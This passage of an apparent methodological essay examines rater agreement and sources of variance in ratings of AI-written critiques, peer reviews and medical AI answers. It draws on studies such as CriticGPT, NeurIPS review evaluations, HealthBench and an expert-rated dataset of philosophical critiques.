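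In the same work, contractors re-rated ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that another contractor had rated "flawless". Without a critique, they substantially marked down only 6% of the answers. With a critique from CriticGPT, they substantially marked down 24%, but this figure covers only answers in which CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that some of the agreement on "flawless" came from two people missing the same problem.

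### Whether a criticism is right and whether it matters

Reviews of scientific papers are a harder case, because nobody has planted the faults. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) divided human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into 2,960 individual criticisms. Forty-five scientists from matching fields spent 469 hours rating them, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. They first decided whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance on three levels, the lowest meaning that the reviewer should have left it out. If it was at least marginally significant, they also decided whether its evidence was sufficient.

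On a composite of the three questions, the AI model GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that human did, but they made up for it because scientists more often considered their correct criticisms significant and well supported.

The scientists rated every criticism in their assigned papers, so a lenient scientist was lenient towards both the human and the AI. But the AI's lead depends on judgments of significance and evidence. If another scientist had a different threshold for calling a point important, the lead could shrink or grow, even if everyone agreed on which criticisms were correct.

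Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, measured agreement between AI models rather than human raters. They built EquiReview-R, a system that checks each criticism in an AI review against the paper and then keeps, narrows or removes it. To evaluate the results, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, judged criticisms independently, and a third, GPT-5.6 Sol, decided the cases where they differed. Agreement was 0.74 on whether a criticism was justified (validity) and 0.52 on how much it mattered (materiality). A criticism counted as major only if resolving it could change a principal claim, the interpretation of a central result or the credibility of the main evaluation.

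Zhang and colleagues do not name the coefficient they used. If 0.52 were the share of all criticisms on which the two models agreed about materiality, the third model would have had to decide at least 48% of them, but it decided only 30.3%. The figures are therefore probably corrected for chance, or else the materiality figure covers only the criticisms that passed the validity question. Either way, they cannot be compared directly with the 75% that Saunders and colleagues report.

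The agreement figures for validity and materiality also cannot stand in for human agreement. All three judges belong to one model family, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their errors may be correlated, which could raise both figures above what independent judges would reach. Correlated errors do not obviously explain why agreement was so much higher on validity than on materiality, so the gap is more informative than either figure alone. The gap appeared even though the judges had a written definition of a major concern and could not get tired or bored. Careful, well-instructed human raters may therefore still disagree somewhat about importance, though only a study of people could confirm this.

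The difference makes sense because a rater can confirm the /safedir_old bug by running the program, but judging how much it matters requires considering who will use the program, what else is wrong with it and how serious a failure would be. To give an overall rating, the rater must also weigh the bug's importance against the critique's errors, length and tone.

### Ratings of whole reviews

Ratings of human-written reviews fit this pattern less well. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) used human ratings to check an automatic measure of review quality. Two experts first rated 30 reviews from AI conferences using guidelines from RottenReviews, a 2025 dataset by Ebrahimi and colleagues. The guidelines cover 12 aspects of a review and its overall quality. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46 for overall quality, and the paper reports an average of 0.18 for the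 12 aspects.

The reported average of 0.18 appears to be a mistake. The 12 alphas listed in the paper average 0.00, and they average 0.18 only if the minus signs are ignored. Six of the 12 are negative, meaning agreement was worse than chance. The highest were 0.27 for whether the review's tone was positive or negative and 0.25 for actionability, or how easily authors could act on the review. The lowest was −0.32 for fairness, and factuality had −0.07.

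The experts agreed more about overall quality than about factuality, which is surprising if factual questions are easier to agree on. One likely reason is that they rated the factuality of whole reviews. A typical review in the study contains about 11 separate points, so a rater has to choose which ones to check and how heavily to count a single error. Alpha, like kappa, can also be low because nearly every review gets the same score. Both could have happened here, and each alpha is imprecise because it is based on only 30 reviews.

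Raters may have agreed more on overall quality because that score does not depend on which aspect they assign a complaint to. Suppose a reviewer writes only that the experiments are weak. One expert may mark the review down for being vague and the other for being unconstructive. They then disagree on both aspects but may still give the review the same low overall score.

Kuznetsov and colleagues then wrote new guidelines with six aspects and broke the judgments into smaller steps. For actionability, a rater decides whether each comment among the weaknesses and questions states an action directly and whether it is clear how to carry it out. These answers determine the comment's score, and the review's score is the average, rounded up. For substantiveness, the rater judges how fully the review covers novelty, methods, evaluation and presentation. Grounding depends on whether authors can tell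 which part of the paper a comment is about and what is wrong with that part.

Agreement rose, with alpha among three raters at 0.62 for substantiveness, 0.53 for actionability and 0.49 for grounding. The actionability figure was about twice the earlier one. But two of the raters had developed the guidelines by labelling these same 30 reviews and discussing the unclear cases, so the gain could come from the guidelines, from practice or from memory of those discussions. Only one person rated each of the remaining 70 reviews, so there is no measure of agreement on new material.

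The other three aspects were objectivity, readability and stance, which is how clearly the review supports or opposes acceptance. More than 90% of the ratings on each were the same, so Kuznetsov and colleagues considered alpha misleading and instead reported quadratic weighted agreement, which gives partial credit for near misses. It averaged 0.97. Under the usual formula, two raters who were always one point apart on a five-point scale would get 1 − 1²/4², or 0.94. A value of 0.97 shows that large disagreements were rare, but it provides almost no evidence about whether raters can tell a balanced review from an unbalanced one.

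The new guidelines also changed what raters were judging. None of the six aspects covers whether the criticisms are true. If a reviewer misread a table and asked for precise changes to it, the review could still score well on actionability and grounding. Raters can agree more easily on features that are visible in the text, but the resulting scores leave out much of what a developer of critics would want to know.

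Even with these guidelines, the choice of rater affected the conclusions. Kuznetsov and colleagues compared each rater's overall scores with their automatic measure on the 30 shared reviews and found correlations of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. With only one rater, they might have judged the measure either mediocre or very good.

### Close calls and obvious ones

Agreement also depends on how much the critiques differ in quality. Suppose each rater sees the true difference between two critiques plus some random error. If the true difference is half a standard deviation of that error, a rater picks the better critique 69% of the time and two raters agree 57% of the time. Two raters agree 73% of the time if the difference is one standard deviation, and 96% of the time if it is two. The same raters, working with the same care, could therefore appear much more reliable on a set of critiques with larger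 differences in quality.

Ratings in Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *AesCanvas*, a dataset about the aesthetics of images, have this character. Two people rated critiques of photographs, paintings and digital images by five AI models, using 100 cases. They considered how well each critique fitted the image, how specific it was, whether its criteria were appropriate and how useful its analysis was. An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, also rated the critiques:

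| Model that wrote the critiques | Average human rating | AI judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| ArtiMuse | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, further trained on image critiques | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| ArtQuant | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The human raters and the AI judge both put two models far ahead of the other three, but disagreed about which of the two was better. The averages cannot show how closely the two human raters agreed with each other. An average of 3.9 could come from two raters who both gave about 4, or from one who gave nearly 5 and another who gave nearly 3.

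Agreement was also very high in an audit of 1,000 of the dataset's training examples, which include critiques and other responses about images. The auditors accepted 95.3% of the examples, with raw agreement of 97%. Hu and colleagues do not say in the main paper whether the auditors were people. If there were two and each accepted 95.3%, chance alone would produce 91% agreement, and kappa would be 0.67. Both would have rejected about 32 examples and they would have disagreed on 30, so they would have agreed on nearly all of the good examples but on only about half of those that at least one of them rejected. An AI model had already screened out the worst examples, so most of the remaining bad ones were probably borderline.

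Many comparisons between strong AI critics may also be close. Kim and colleagues found a 21.0% overlap between the criticisms that pairs of AI reviewers made of the same paper, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers. If two critiques raise the same correct objection, a rater has to choose between them on emphasis, wording or the importance of their remaining points. Raters may then agree less than they did about older critics, when often only one of the two critiques found the bug.

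When agreement falls over time, the cause may be the raters or the critiques. A developer can check which by adding to every batch some pairs with a known large difference in quality, such as one critique that names an inserted bug and another that misses it. If raters still agree on those pairs but agree less on the rest, the critiques have probably become harder to tell apart.

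## Studies that have estimated the sources of variance

No published study appears to have estimated rater, task and occasion effects together for ratings of AI-written critiques. Most studies of such ratings report only how often raters agree.

Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, come closest in design. They collected feedback on 90 student answers to questions asking what a piece of code does. Each answer received four messages, three from teaching assistants and one from OpenAI's o1 model, and three raters scored all 360 messages without knowing who or what had written them. Because every rater scored several messages about every answer, it is possible to separate the effects of answer, message and rater, and to check whether a rater is generous to every message about a particular answer. But no rater scored the same message twice, so the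 data can't show how much a rater's scores vary from one occasion to another. The raters also discussed their disagreements on three practice batches of 20 messages, which makes those scores less independent.

Two much larger studies have estimated variance components for related ratings. In one, people rated human-written reviews of scientific papers, and in the other, AI answers to medical questions.

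### Ratings of peer reviews at NeurIPS 2022

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, asked volunteers to rate the reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. The 7,740 evaluators had access to the papers and made 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 reviews. Of the evaluators, 3,429 were authors rating reviews of their own papers and 2,395 had reviewed the same paper. The others were 493 meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewing of several papers, and 1,423 external reviewers who had not handled the paper. Everyone gave each review an overall score on a seven-point scale and rated its understanding of the paper, coverage, substantiation and constructiveness on five-point scales.

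Goldberg and colleagues measured disagreement using cases in which two evaluators had both scored the same two reviews. The evaluators ranked the reviews in opposite orders 28–32% of the time, depending on the question. These figures leave out ties, which made up 29% of pairs of overall scores. If ties counted as coin flips, as in the CriticGPT work, agreement on overall quality would fall from about 70% to between 60% and 64%, depending on whether the 29% refers to pairs of scores from one evaluator or to comparisons between two evaluators.

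They then fitted a model with three terms:

score = quality of the review + leniency of the evaluator + residual

The estimated variance of quality was 0.581. The variance of leniency was 0.441 times as large for external reviewers and 0.780 times as large for authors, and the residual variance was 1.467 times as large for everyone. For an external reviewer, the total is therefore 1 + 0.441 + 1.467 = 2.908 times the quality variance, and quality accounts for 1/2.908, or 34%, of the variation in scores. The same conversion for all four groups gives:

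| Evaluator | Quality | Leniency | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| External reviewer | 34% | 15% | 50% |
| Meta-reviewer | 34% | 16% | 50% |
| Another reviewer of the same paper | 34% | 15% | 51% |
| Author of the paper | 31% | 24% | 45% |

For a single rating, the generalizability coefficient, which ignores leniency, is 1/(1 + 1.467), or 0.41. The dependability coefficient, which includes it, is 0.34 for external reviewers. Two external reviewers who score the same review would differ by about 1.2 points on average, while two randomly chosen reviews differ in quality by only about 0.9 points. The fitted model also matches the disagreement counts fairly well. Assuming normally distributed effects, it predicts that two evaluators will put two reviews in the same order about 63% of the time.

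An earlier analysis applied the same model to the scores that NeurIPS reviewers gave to papers in 2014. The estimated leniency variance was 0.19 times the quality variance and the residual variance was 1.01 times, so quality accounted for about 45% of the variation in paper scores. A single rating therefore seems to be less informative about the quality of a review than about the quality of a paper. This may be because reviews differ less in quality than papers do, rather than because people judge reviews less carefully.

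### What the NeurIPS estimates mix together

The model has no term for the paper under review, which is the task in this setting. Evaluators other than authors rated reviews of only one paper, and the average evaluator made about three ratings. An evaluator's leniency is therefore hard to separate from their reaction to one paper's reviews as a group. For example, an evaluator who thinks a paper is bad may mark down all three favourable reviews of it. The model would count this as general harshness, even if the evaluator would have rated another paper's reviews generously. A bad mood would also count as harshness if the evaluator scored all three reviews in one sitting.

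Leaving out the paper can also distort the quality estimate. Some papers probably attract better reviews than others, and everyone who rates those reviews will tend to give high scores. The paper then makes two people's scores for the same review more similar, which raises the estimated variance of quality. It also makes one person's scores for different reviews of that paper more similar, which raises the estimated variance of leniency. The coefficient of 0.41 may therefore be too high for comparisons between reviews of the same paper, which most resemble the training of a critic.

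The residual combines an evaluator's lasting preferences for particular reviews, momentary slips, and any effect of the session on particular reviews. The model assumes the same residual variance for all four groups, so it cannot show whether authors judge individual reviews more erratically than other people do. Part of the authors' high leniency variance probably comes from their preference for reviews that recommend accepting their paper. An author would look lenient after receiving three favourable reviews and harsh after three unfavourable ones.

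Goldberg and colleagues also examined whether evaluators weigh the four criteria differently. They fitted a single rule for turning the four criterion scores into an overall score, requiring only that a better criterion score never lowers the result. Evaluators' overall scores differed from the rule's by about 0.45 points on average. Some of this difference may come from qualities that the four criteria don't cover. Different weightings can't fully explain the disagreement, because evaluators disagreed about as often on the separate criteria as on overall quality.

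### Physicians' verdicts on AI answers

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed part of HealthBench, a dataset for evaluating medical AI. In that part, physicians read a conversation about health, an AI answer and a written criterion, and recorded whether the answer met the criterion. They rated answers, not critiques, but the task resembles checking whether a critique names a particular bug. The data contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one combination of conversation, answer and criterion. Physicians said the criterion was met 77% of the time, and they disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the cases.

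Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model with one effect for the physician and one for the criterion:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician component is small. A physician one standard deviation more lenient than average says "met" only about 7 percentage points more often. The criterion component shows that AI answers meet some criteria much more often than others.

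Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the residual as noise, made up of physicians' individual reactions to particular cases and inconsistency within each physician. But their model has no effect for the case, so the residual also contains real differences between cases and could be large even if physicians never disagreed. Suppose two physicians agree that one answer tells the patient to seek emergency care when necessary and that another answer fails to do so. Their verdicts differ between the two cases, and because neither the physicians nor the criterion can explain this difference, the model puts it in the residual.

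Another figure in the same paper makes it possible to estimate how much of the variation is disagreement. If a share p of physicians would say that a case meets the criterion, the variance of their verdicts on that case is p(1 − p). Two randomly chosen physicians disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is exactly twice as much. The average variance within cases is therefore half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas report a rate of 0.220, which gives:

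variance within cases = 0.220 / 2 = 0.110

share of the total = 0.110 / 0.1807 = 61%

The other 39% comes from differences between cases. Borgohain and Mariathas do not make this calculation. It is approximate, but it uses only the disagreement rate and the total variance and does not depend on how their model divides the total. Combining it with their estimates for physicians and criteria gives a rough new division:

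| Source | Original model | With cases separated |
|---|---|---|
| Physician leniency | 2% | 2% |
| Criterion | 16% | 16% |
| Real differences between cases with the same criterion | part of the residual | 23% |
| Physicians' reactions to particular cases, and noise | part of the residual | 59% |

Disagreement about particular cases is still the largest source of variation, as Borgohain and Mariathas argue, but it accounts for about 59% of the variation rather than 82%.

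The recalculation also resolves an apparent conflict with MedHELM, another medical evaluation. The intraclass correlation between clinicians in MedHELM is 0.43, which means that 43% of the variance comes from differences between the things they rated. The comparable figure for HealthBench is 39%. Borgohain and Mariathas instead compare the 0.43 with their 2.4%, which is the share of variance that comes from differences in physicians' leniency, and suggest that yes/no verdicts may explain the gap.

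Borgohain and Mariathas found few features that could predict disagreement. Medical specialty and the text of the case predicted little, and removing the verdicts of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians changed the overall disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The clearest predictor was missing or ambiguous information. Physicians split on 28% of cases where the conversation left out relevant facts or was unclear, but on only 13% of the others. Among those others, the rate was still 13% when the medical question had no settled answer. But whether information was missing or ambiguous explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. A similar problem could affect critique ratings if raters don't know what a program is for.

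Disagreement was most common for answers of middling quality and fell to 1.9% for answers that physicians almost always passed. This pattern is partly circular, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality using the same verdicts, and an answer can only have a near-perfect pass rate if physicians rarely disagree about it. When they excluded each case from its own quality measure, quality explained 3.0% of the disagreement, down from 8.3%. Physicians do seem to disagree more about borderline answers, but the effect is weaker than it first appears.

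### Why leniency differs between the studies

Leniency accounts for 15% of the variation in external reviewers' scores at NeurIPS but only about 2% of the variation in physicians' verdicts. The rating scale is one likely reason. Evaluators giving a seven-point overall score must decide for themselves what separates a 4 from a 5, so a generous evaluator can score everything higher. A physician judging whether an answer meets a written criterion has less room for leniency, which changes the verdict only when the answer barely meets or barely misses the criterion.

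The loss of detail in yes/no verdicts can explain about half of the gap. Suppose each physician forms an impression on a continuous scale and says "met" whenever it passes a threshold, and leniency accounts for 15% of the variance in these impressions. If 77% of impressions pass and the effects are normally distributed, leniency will account for about 8% of the variance in the verdicts. The observed figure is much lower, at 2.4%, so something else must also be reducing it.

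The number of judgments per rater probably matters too. The average physician judged about 327 cases, so reactions to particular conversations largely averaged out of the leniency estimate. The NeurIPS evaluators each gave about three ratings, in most cases all for reviews of the same paper, so their reactions to that paper could not average out. The true difference in leniency between the two groups may therefore be smaller than estimated.

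Physicians may also be strict about some criteria and lenient about others. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for each physician's strictness on each criterion, it accounted for about half of the variance previously attributed to the criterion, or roughly 8% of the total variance. A physician who is strict about emergency referrals but lenient about tone will seem ordinary on average, even though the choice of physician strongly affects the verdict on either criterion. A rater of critiques could likewise be harsh on nitpicks but forgiving of missed bugs, which a single leniency score would hide.

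The emoji study by Sadab and Sakhawat supports the idea that vague scales increase differences in leniency. Its three raters used a scale from 1 to 5 without specific criteria, and their average ratings were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. Leniency accounted for 29.1% of the variance among the random effects, and raters' reactions to particular sentences accounted for another 22.9%. The leniency estimate is very imprecise because there were only three raters, but the differences in their averages can't come from some raters getting better outputs, since every rater scored every output.

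Despite their different leniency estimates, the two large studies have similar dependability for a single rating, 0.34 for external reviewers at NeurIPS and 0.39 for physicians. The physicians' underlying agreement is probably better than this comparison suggests, because reducing an impression to yes or no loses information. Under the same threshold assumption as before, a disagreement rate of 22% implies a correlation of about 0.60 between two physicians' impressions of a case. Some of that correlation comes from the mix of easy and hard criteria, since physicians can agree on which criteria are easy or hard without judging any individual answer well.

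Which study is most relevant to critique ratings depends on what raters are asked to do. Giving a critique an overall score from 1 to 7 is more like the NeurIPS ratings, and leniency could matter a great deal if different people score different critiques. Checking a critique for a named bug is more like the HealthBench task, where leniency has little effect. In both cases, the largest source of error is a mixture of individual taste and noise, which side-by-side comparisons would not remove. This mixture makes up about 50% of the variance for external reviewers at NeurIPS and 59% in HealthBench.

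### How much taste a residual can hide

Some of that mixture may be predictable once an analysis accounts for what each rater values. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) tested this in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, using 239,521 ratings of published biomedical papers by 12,649 experts. The experts rated papers as good, very good or exceptional on a platform called H1 Connect, and could add tags such as "new finding" or "good for teaching".

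In a simple model, experts' leniency accounted for 26% of the variance and the papers for 18%. When Ward and colleagues let each expert weight six attributes derived from the tags differently, these personal weightings appeared to account for 49.5% of the variance. They concluded that much of the previously unexplained variation was systematic. If so, much of the unexplained variance in critique ratings could also reflect raters' stable preferences.

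Their other figures suggest a much smaller effect. Before they added the weightings, leniency accounted for 25% of the variance, papers and journals for 15%, and the residual for 60%. Afterwards, with the weightings excluded and the remaining shares rescaled to total 100%, these figures were 23%, 14% and 63%. The weightings therefore seem to explain almost none of what was previously residual variance. Ward and colleagues also report that the full model explains 42% of the variance, but their shares for leniency, weightings, papers and journals add up to 68%. This mismatch could arise from adding up the variances of the weightings without allowing for how much the attributes themselves vary. If the 42% is correct, the weightings account for roughly 7% of the variance.

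Even the 7% may not be purely a matter of taste, because the experts chose the tags themselves. An expert who adds "new finding" mainly to papers they already admire will appear to value novelty highly. When Ward and colleagues shuffled the attributes at random, the weightings' share fell to 0.6%. This shows that ratings and tags are linked, but not which influenced the other. A study of critiques could avoid this problem by having people other than the raters record each critique's features, such as its length, its number of false claims and whether it names the reference flaw, before testing how much weight each rater gives them.

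## Why expert raters disagree, and how far discussion settles it

Variance estimates show how much raters disagree about particular items, but not why. One way to find out is to have raters explain their scores to each other. Cooper and colleagues did this for critiques of arguments in philosophy, politics and AI safety, where raters can't run a program or look for an inserted bug.

The version of their dataset described in September 2025 has 951 critiques of 442 positions, which range from single statements to long essays. AI models wrote 478 of the critiques. Six researchers rated the critiques. Emery Cooper rated all but five, and at least 609 have no rating from anyone else. Rating a short critique of a short position took about 5 to 15 minutes.

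### One critique, four opinions

One position in the dataset holds that people without money are still free, because only active interference by others can take away freedom. A critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removes their legs at birth. Both live with the same constraint, so the critique finds it odd to call the first free to walk and the second unfree. Four raters gave it these scores, on scales from 0 to 1:

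| | Cooper | Kastner | Nguyen | Oesterheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Correctness | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Overall | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Centrality is how much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false. Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Their product is the proportion by which the critique should reduce a reader's belief in the position. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would be enough for Z, which makes Z 75% likely. Refuting X lowers this to 50%, a third less, so an attack on X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique only half refutes X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6.

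Raters start from this product and adjust it for insight, clarity and errors to get the overall score. Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true, so even a trivial critique can score 1.00. Raters also score dead weight (content that contributes nothing) and whether the critique sticks to a single issue. All four raters gave this critique perfect marks on both.

The raters agreed that the position would fail if the critique succeeded, but not on whether the comparison works. AI judgments of paper reviews showed the opposite pattern, with more agreement on whether a criticism was right than on whether it mattered. Here the critique's main claim is that something is counterintuitive, and a rater who doesn't share that intuition may score the claim as false. Under the rubric, raters should combine their own intuition with a guess about what the average person would find intuitive,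 and they can differ on both.

### The rating test

To see how far discussion could reduce such differences, the researchers used a random set of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld, Chi Nguyen and Alexander Kastner rated all 52, while Lukas Gloor rated 43 and Lukas Finnveden 23. They first rated the critiques without seeing each other's scores, then discussed and revised the scores in two meetings totalling seven to eight hours, and for some further time in writing. The instructions were to change a score only for reasons to do with the arguments, never just because others disagreed.

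Cooper and colleagues measured the distance between two ratings of a critique as a number from 0, for identical ratings, to 1. Half of it is the gap between the overall scores. The other half is a weighted average of the gaps on the remaining scores, with centrality and strength entering only as their product:

distance = 0.5 × overall gap + 0.2 × gap in centrality × strength + 0.1 × correctness gap + 0.1 × clarity gap + 0.05 × dead-weight gap + 0.05 × single-issue gap

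If the reference rater finds a critique too unclear to judge properly, only the gaps in the clarity and overall scores count, with equal weight. By this formula, Cooper and Oesterheld are 0.40 apart on the critique about freedom but only 0.06 apart on the critique of approval voting from the opening section.

The researchers then compared everyone's scores with the average of the raters' final scores:

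| Scores | Average distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Raters' first scores | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Cooper's first scores | 0.123 |
| Cooper's scores after re-checking them alone | 0.077 |
| Raters' final scores | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5, the best AI judge tested | 0.169 |

Discussion clearly brought the raters closer together, but they ended up further apart than these distances suggest, because each rater's own scores make up between a sixth and a quarter of the final average. Measured against the other raters alone, the final distances would be about 0.07 to 0.09.

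The average didn't include GPT-5's ratings, so the comparison is slightly unfair to it. But GPT-5 also did worse against ratings made before any discussion. On the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld had rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average, and GPT-5's differed from them by 0.208.

Discussion seems to have changed the scores more than the order. For each pair of critiques of the same position, Cooper and colleagues counted no error if a rater put them in the same order as the final average, and otherwise counted the gap between the two critiques' final scores. Reversing critiques with final scores of 0.45 and 0.43 therefore counts as an error of only 0.02. The raters' first scores had average errors of 0.007 to 0.024, compared with 0.068 for GPT-5. The sample is small, and the 95% margin for GPT-5 is as large as its error. If the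 result holds, though, independent first ratings may be good enough to teach a critic which of two critiques is better, even when the scores need more work.

### What agreement after discussion shows

The raters may have agreed more after discussion because they had corrected each other's oversights, or because a small group of colleagues had talked themselves into a shared view. The distances alone can't distinguish these explanations, because they are measured from the final average. They shrink whenever the raters' scores move closer together, whether or not the scores become more accurate.

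Cooper's re-check is the best evidence that raters changed their scores to correct mistakes. She reviewed most of her scores before seeing anyone else's, which cut her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. Her final distance was between 0.058 and 0.069, so at least 70% of the total reduction came before the discussion. Raters therefore seem to find many of the same problems by carefully rechecking their own scores as they do in a meeting.

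A re-check would also take much less time than a meeting. If all six raters attended throughout, the meetings took about 50 minutes of their combined time per critique. A re-check would need only one person for perhaps 15 minutes, even if it took as long as a new rating.

Other things could have contributed to the improvement. Cooper had rated many of the critiques under earlier versions of the rubric, so some of her changes may have only updated old scores to match the current one. She could also see ratings from the best AI judges, although she felt they helped little compared with the re-check. She also brought her revised scores to the meetings, where they could move the final average closer to her own.

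Three large disagreements, including the one over the critique about freedom, remained after the meetings, so the raters did not simply defer to each other. In another case, raters with opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was right still largely agreed on its strength, which supports the claim that people can judge an argument without first settling the question it is about. But some of the other disagreements were resolved only in a loose sense, since Cooper and colleagues counted any disagreement as "resolved" if the raters ended at most 0.3 apart. One rater could still give an overall score of 0.5, which under the rubric is only for critiques that pose a significant problem, while another gave 0.2.

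A group can also converge by adopting a convention. For example, the raters initially disagreed about how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. Neither a strict nor a lenient rater has overlooked anything, but after several hours they may settle on a common standard. If they write it into the rubric, new raters can apply it too. Otherwise, only that group shares the standard, and a developer who hires other people will not get the same scores.

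A better test would divide the raters into two groups that discuss the same critiques separately. If discussion mainly corrects oversights, the two groups should end up with similar ratings. If it mainly produces local conventions, raters will agree within each group, but the groups will still differ. The groups should also include people from outside the original team. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a different choice of raters could have given different results. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey of datasets that rate arguments, found little social and demographic diversity among the raters.

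Agreement after discussion also isn't a measure of reliability. Four people who have discussed a critique no longer provide four independent measurements, so a generalizability coefficient based on their final scores would overstate how well new raters would agree. Analysts should use the scores from before discussion instead. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the announcement of an early version of the dataset, reports that it keeps the ratings from both before and after discussion, along with explanations.

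Even after all this effort, the experts' ratings remain noisy. The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques and become a benchmark called LMCA. According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, an AI judge's score on LMCA is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that a perfect judge would score only about 85. The best models were still well below that in August 2026.

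In classical test theory, the correlation between true scores and noisy ones is the square root of the noisy scores' reliability, so a ceiling of 0.85 implies a reliability of about 0.72. This is about twice the reliability of a single rating at NeurIPS, but the NeurIPS reviews may have differed less in quality. The 2025 version of this dataset had an average overall score only a little above 0.3 and included many plainly bad critiques, which raters can easily agree on.

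### Where the disagreements came from

The hardest disagreements to resolve were usually about what a text meant. One text was a blog post by Oesterheld about how people should reason about their own place in the world. Raters debated whether it had one main conclusion or several, even though Oesterheld was on the team. A critique of one of its opening assumptions would be central on one reading and much less so on another.

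The rubric makes such differences matter more, because a critique should get a very low score if it refutes only one of two equally plausible readings of a position. A rater who sees only the refuted reading may give the critique close to 1, while a rater who sees both gives it close to 0. Discussion works well if the first rater has missed a reading. It doesn't help if the raters find each other's readings implausible, which is why one of the three large disagreements remained after discussion.

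Cooper and colleagues found a related problem with AI-written critiques. Models sometimes make a correct point, seemingly by accident, and then explain it in a way that shows no understanding of it. For example, a critique of the /safedir program might call the folder check unsafe but give a file name containing a space as its example. Under the rubric, a bad example does not normally reduce a critique's strength unless it changes what the critique means, so the rater must decide whether the critique is about the real bug. Someone who already knows the bug may read it into the vague first sentence, so raters who have a description of the bug, as in the CriticGPT work, may be especially generous.

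Raters also disagreed about whether a position had already allowed for an objection. One position was that the state should enforce ethnic mixing in every residential district, if necessary by relocating households. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. The four raters gave it overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. A rater could argue that anyone who proposes forced relocation already knows that it restricts choice, so the critique adds little. Another could reply that the position neither mentions nor answers this objection. This disagreement also remained large after discussion. The raters were much closer on the critique's correctness, which they scored between 0.75 and 0.87.

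Raters also had to decide how much to assume about the wider debate. In one case, the position was that choosing a deaf embryo during fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique appealed to the view that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. Choosing the embryo harms no one in this sense, because the deaf child would otherwise not have existed. Many people find this view appealing, which makes the critique look strong, but philosophers have raised well-known objections to the view. Raters could score the critique as it would strike a newcomer or in light of those objections. They tried to strike a balance but did not always agree on where.

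Some disagreements had little effect on the overall score. Finnveden gave the critique of approval voting 0.34 for centrality and 0.94 for strength, while Cooper gave it 0.50 and 0.67. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.32 for Finnveden and 0.34 for Cooper, and both gave the critique 0.35 overall. They had presumably divided the same judgment differently. Raters can see the same critique as a strong attack on a minor claim or a weak attack on a major one, depending on what they think it is meant to prove. Such cases are so common that Cooper and colleagues do not try to resolve them and compare only the products. Using the separate strength scores to train a critic would add unnecessary noise.

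Large gaps in correctness scores often arose because a rater had simply misjudged how much of a critique was true, and raters usually resolved them easily. When strength scores fell between about 0.2 and 0.8 and differed by less than 0.3, raters sometimes found no concrete reason for the gap even after discussion. But when one rater had given 0.01 and another 0.1, discussing it usually revealed a clear consideration or a different reading. The physicians in HealthBench likewise disagreed more about answers of middling quality. For critiques, this suggests that a difference of 0.1 near the middle of the scale means much less than the same difference near the bottom.

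Raters' own philosophical views affected their judgments of thought experiments, such as the one about legs, but mattered less than differences of interpretation. Cooper and colleagues expect more context to reduce several kinds of disagreement, because stating a position's assumptions makes it clearer what has already been conceded. They also recommend positions that take some length to refute, because it is harder to mistake a vague AI critique for a sophisticated argument than for a simple, obvious one.

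### Error or information

Researchers who study data labelling disagree about how to handle the differences that remain between raters. In an example from Thomas et al. (2026) that resembles rating critiques, one experienced teacher may label a tutor's hint as effective support, while another, with an equally valid view of teaching, thinks it gives away the answer. A researcher could average the two labels, ask the teachers to agree on one, or record both.

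The four overall scores for the critique about freedom average 0.63, which is close to the 0.70 that two of the raters gave but far above Cooper's 0.35. Averaging is reasonable if the scores are noisy measurements of the same thing, or if the aim is to estimate the universe score, the average over all acceptable raters. Four raters give only a rough estimate of the universe score. The standard error is about 0.10, so four others might easily have averaged 0.53 or 0.73. The average also doesn't show that one rater thought the comparison mostly failed and three thought it mostly worked.

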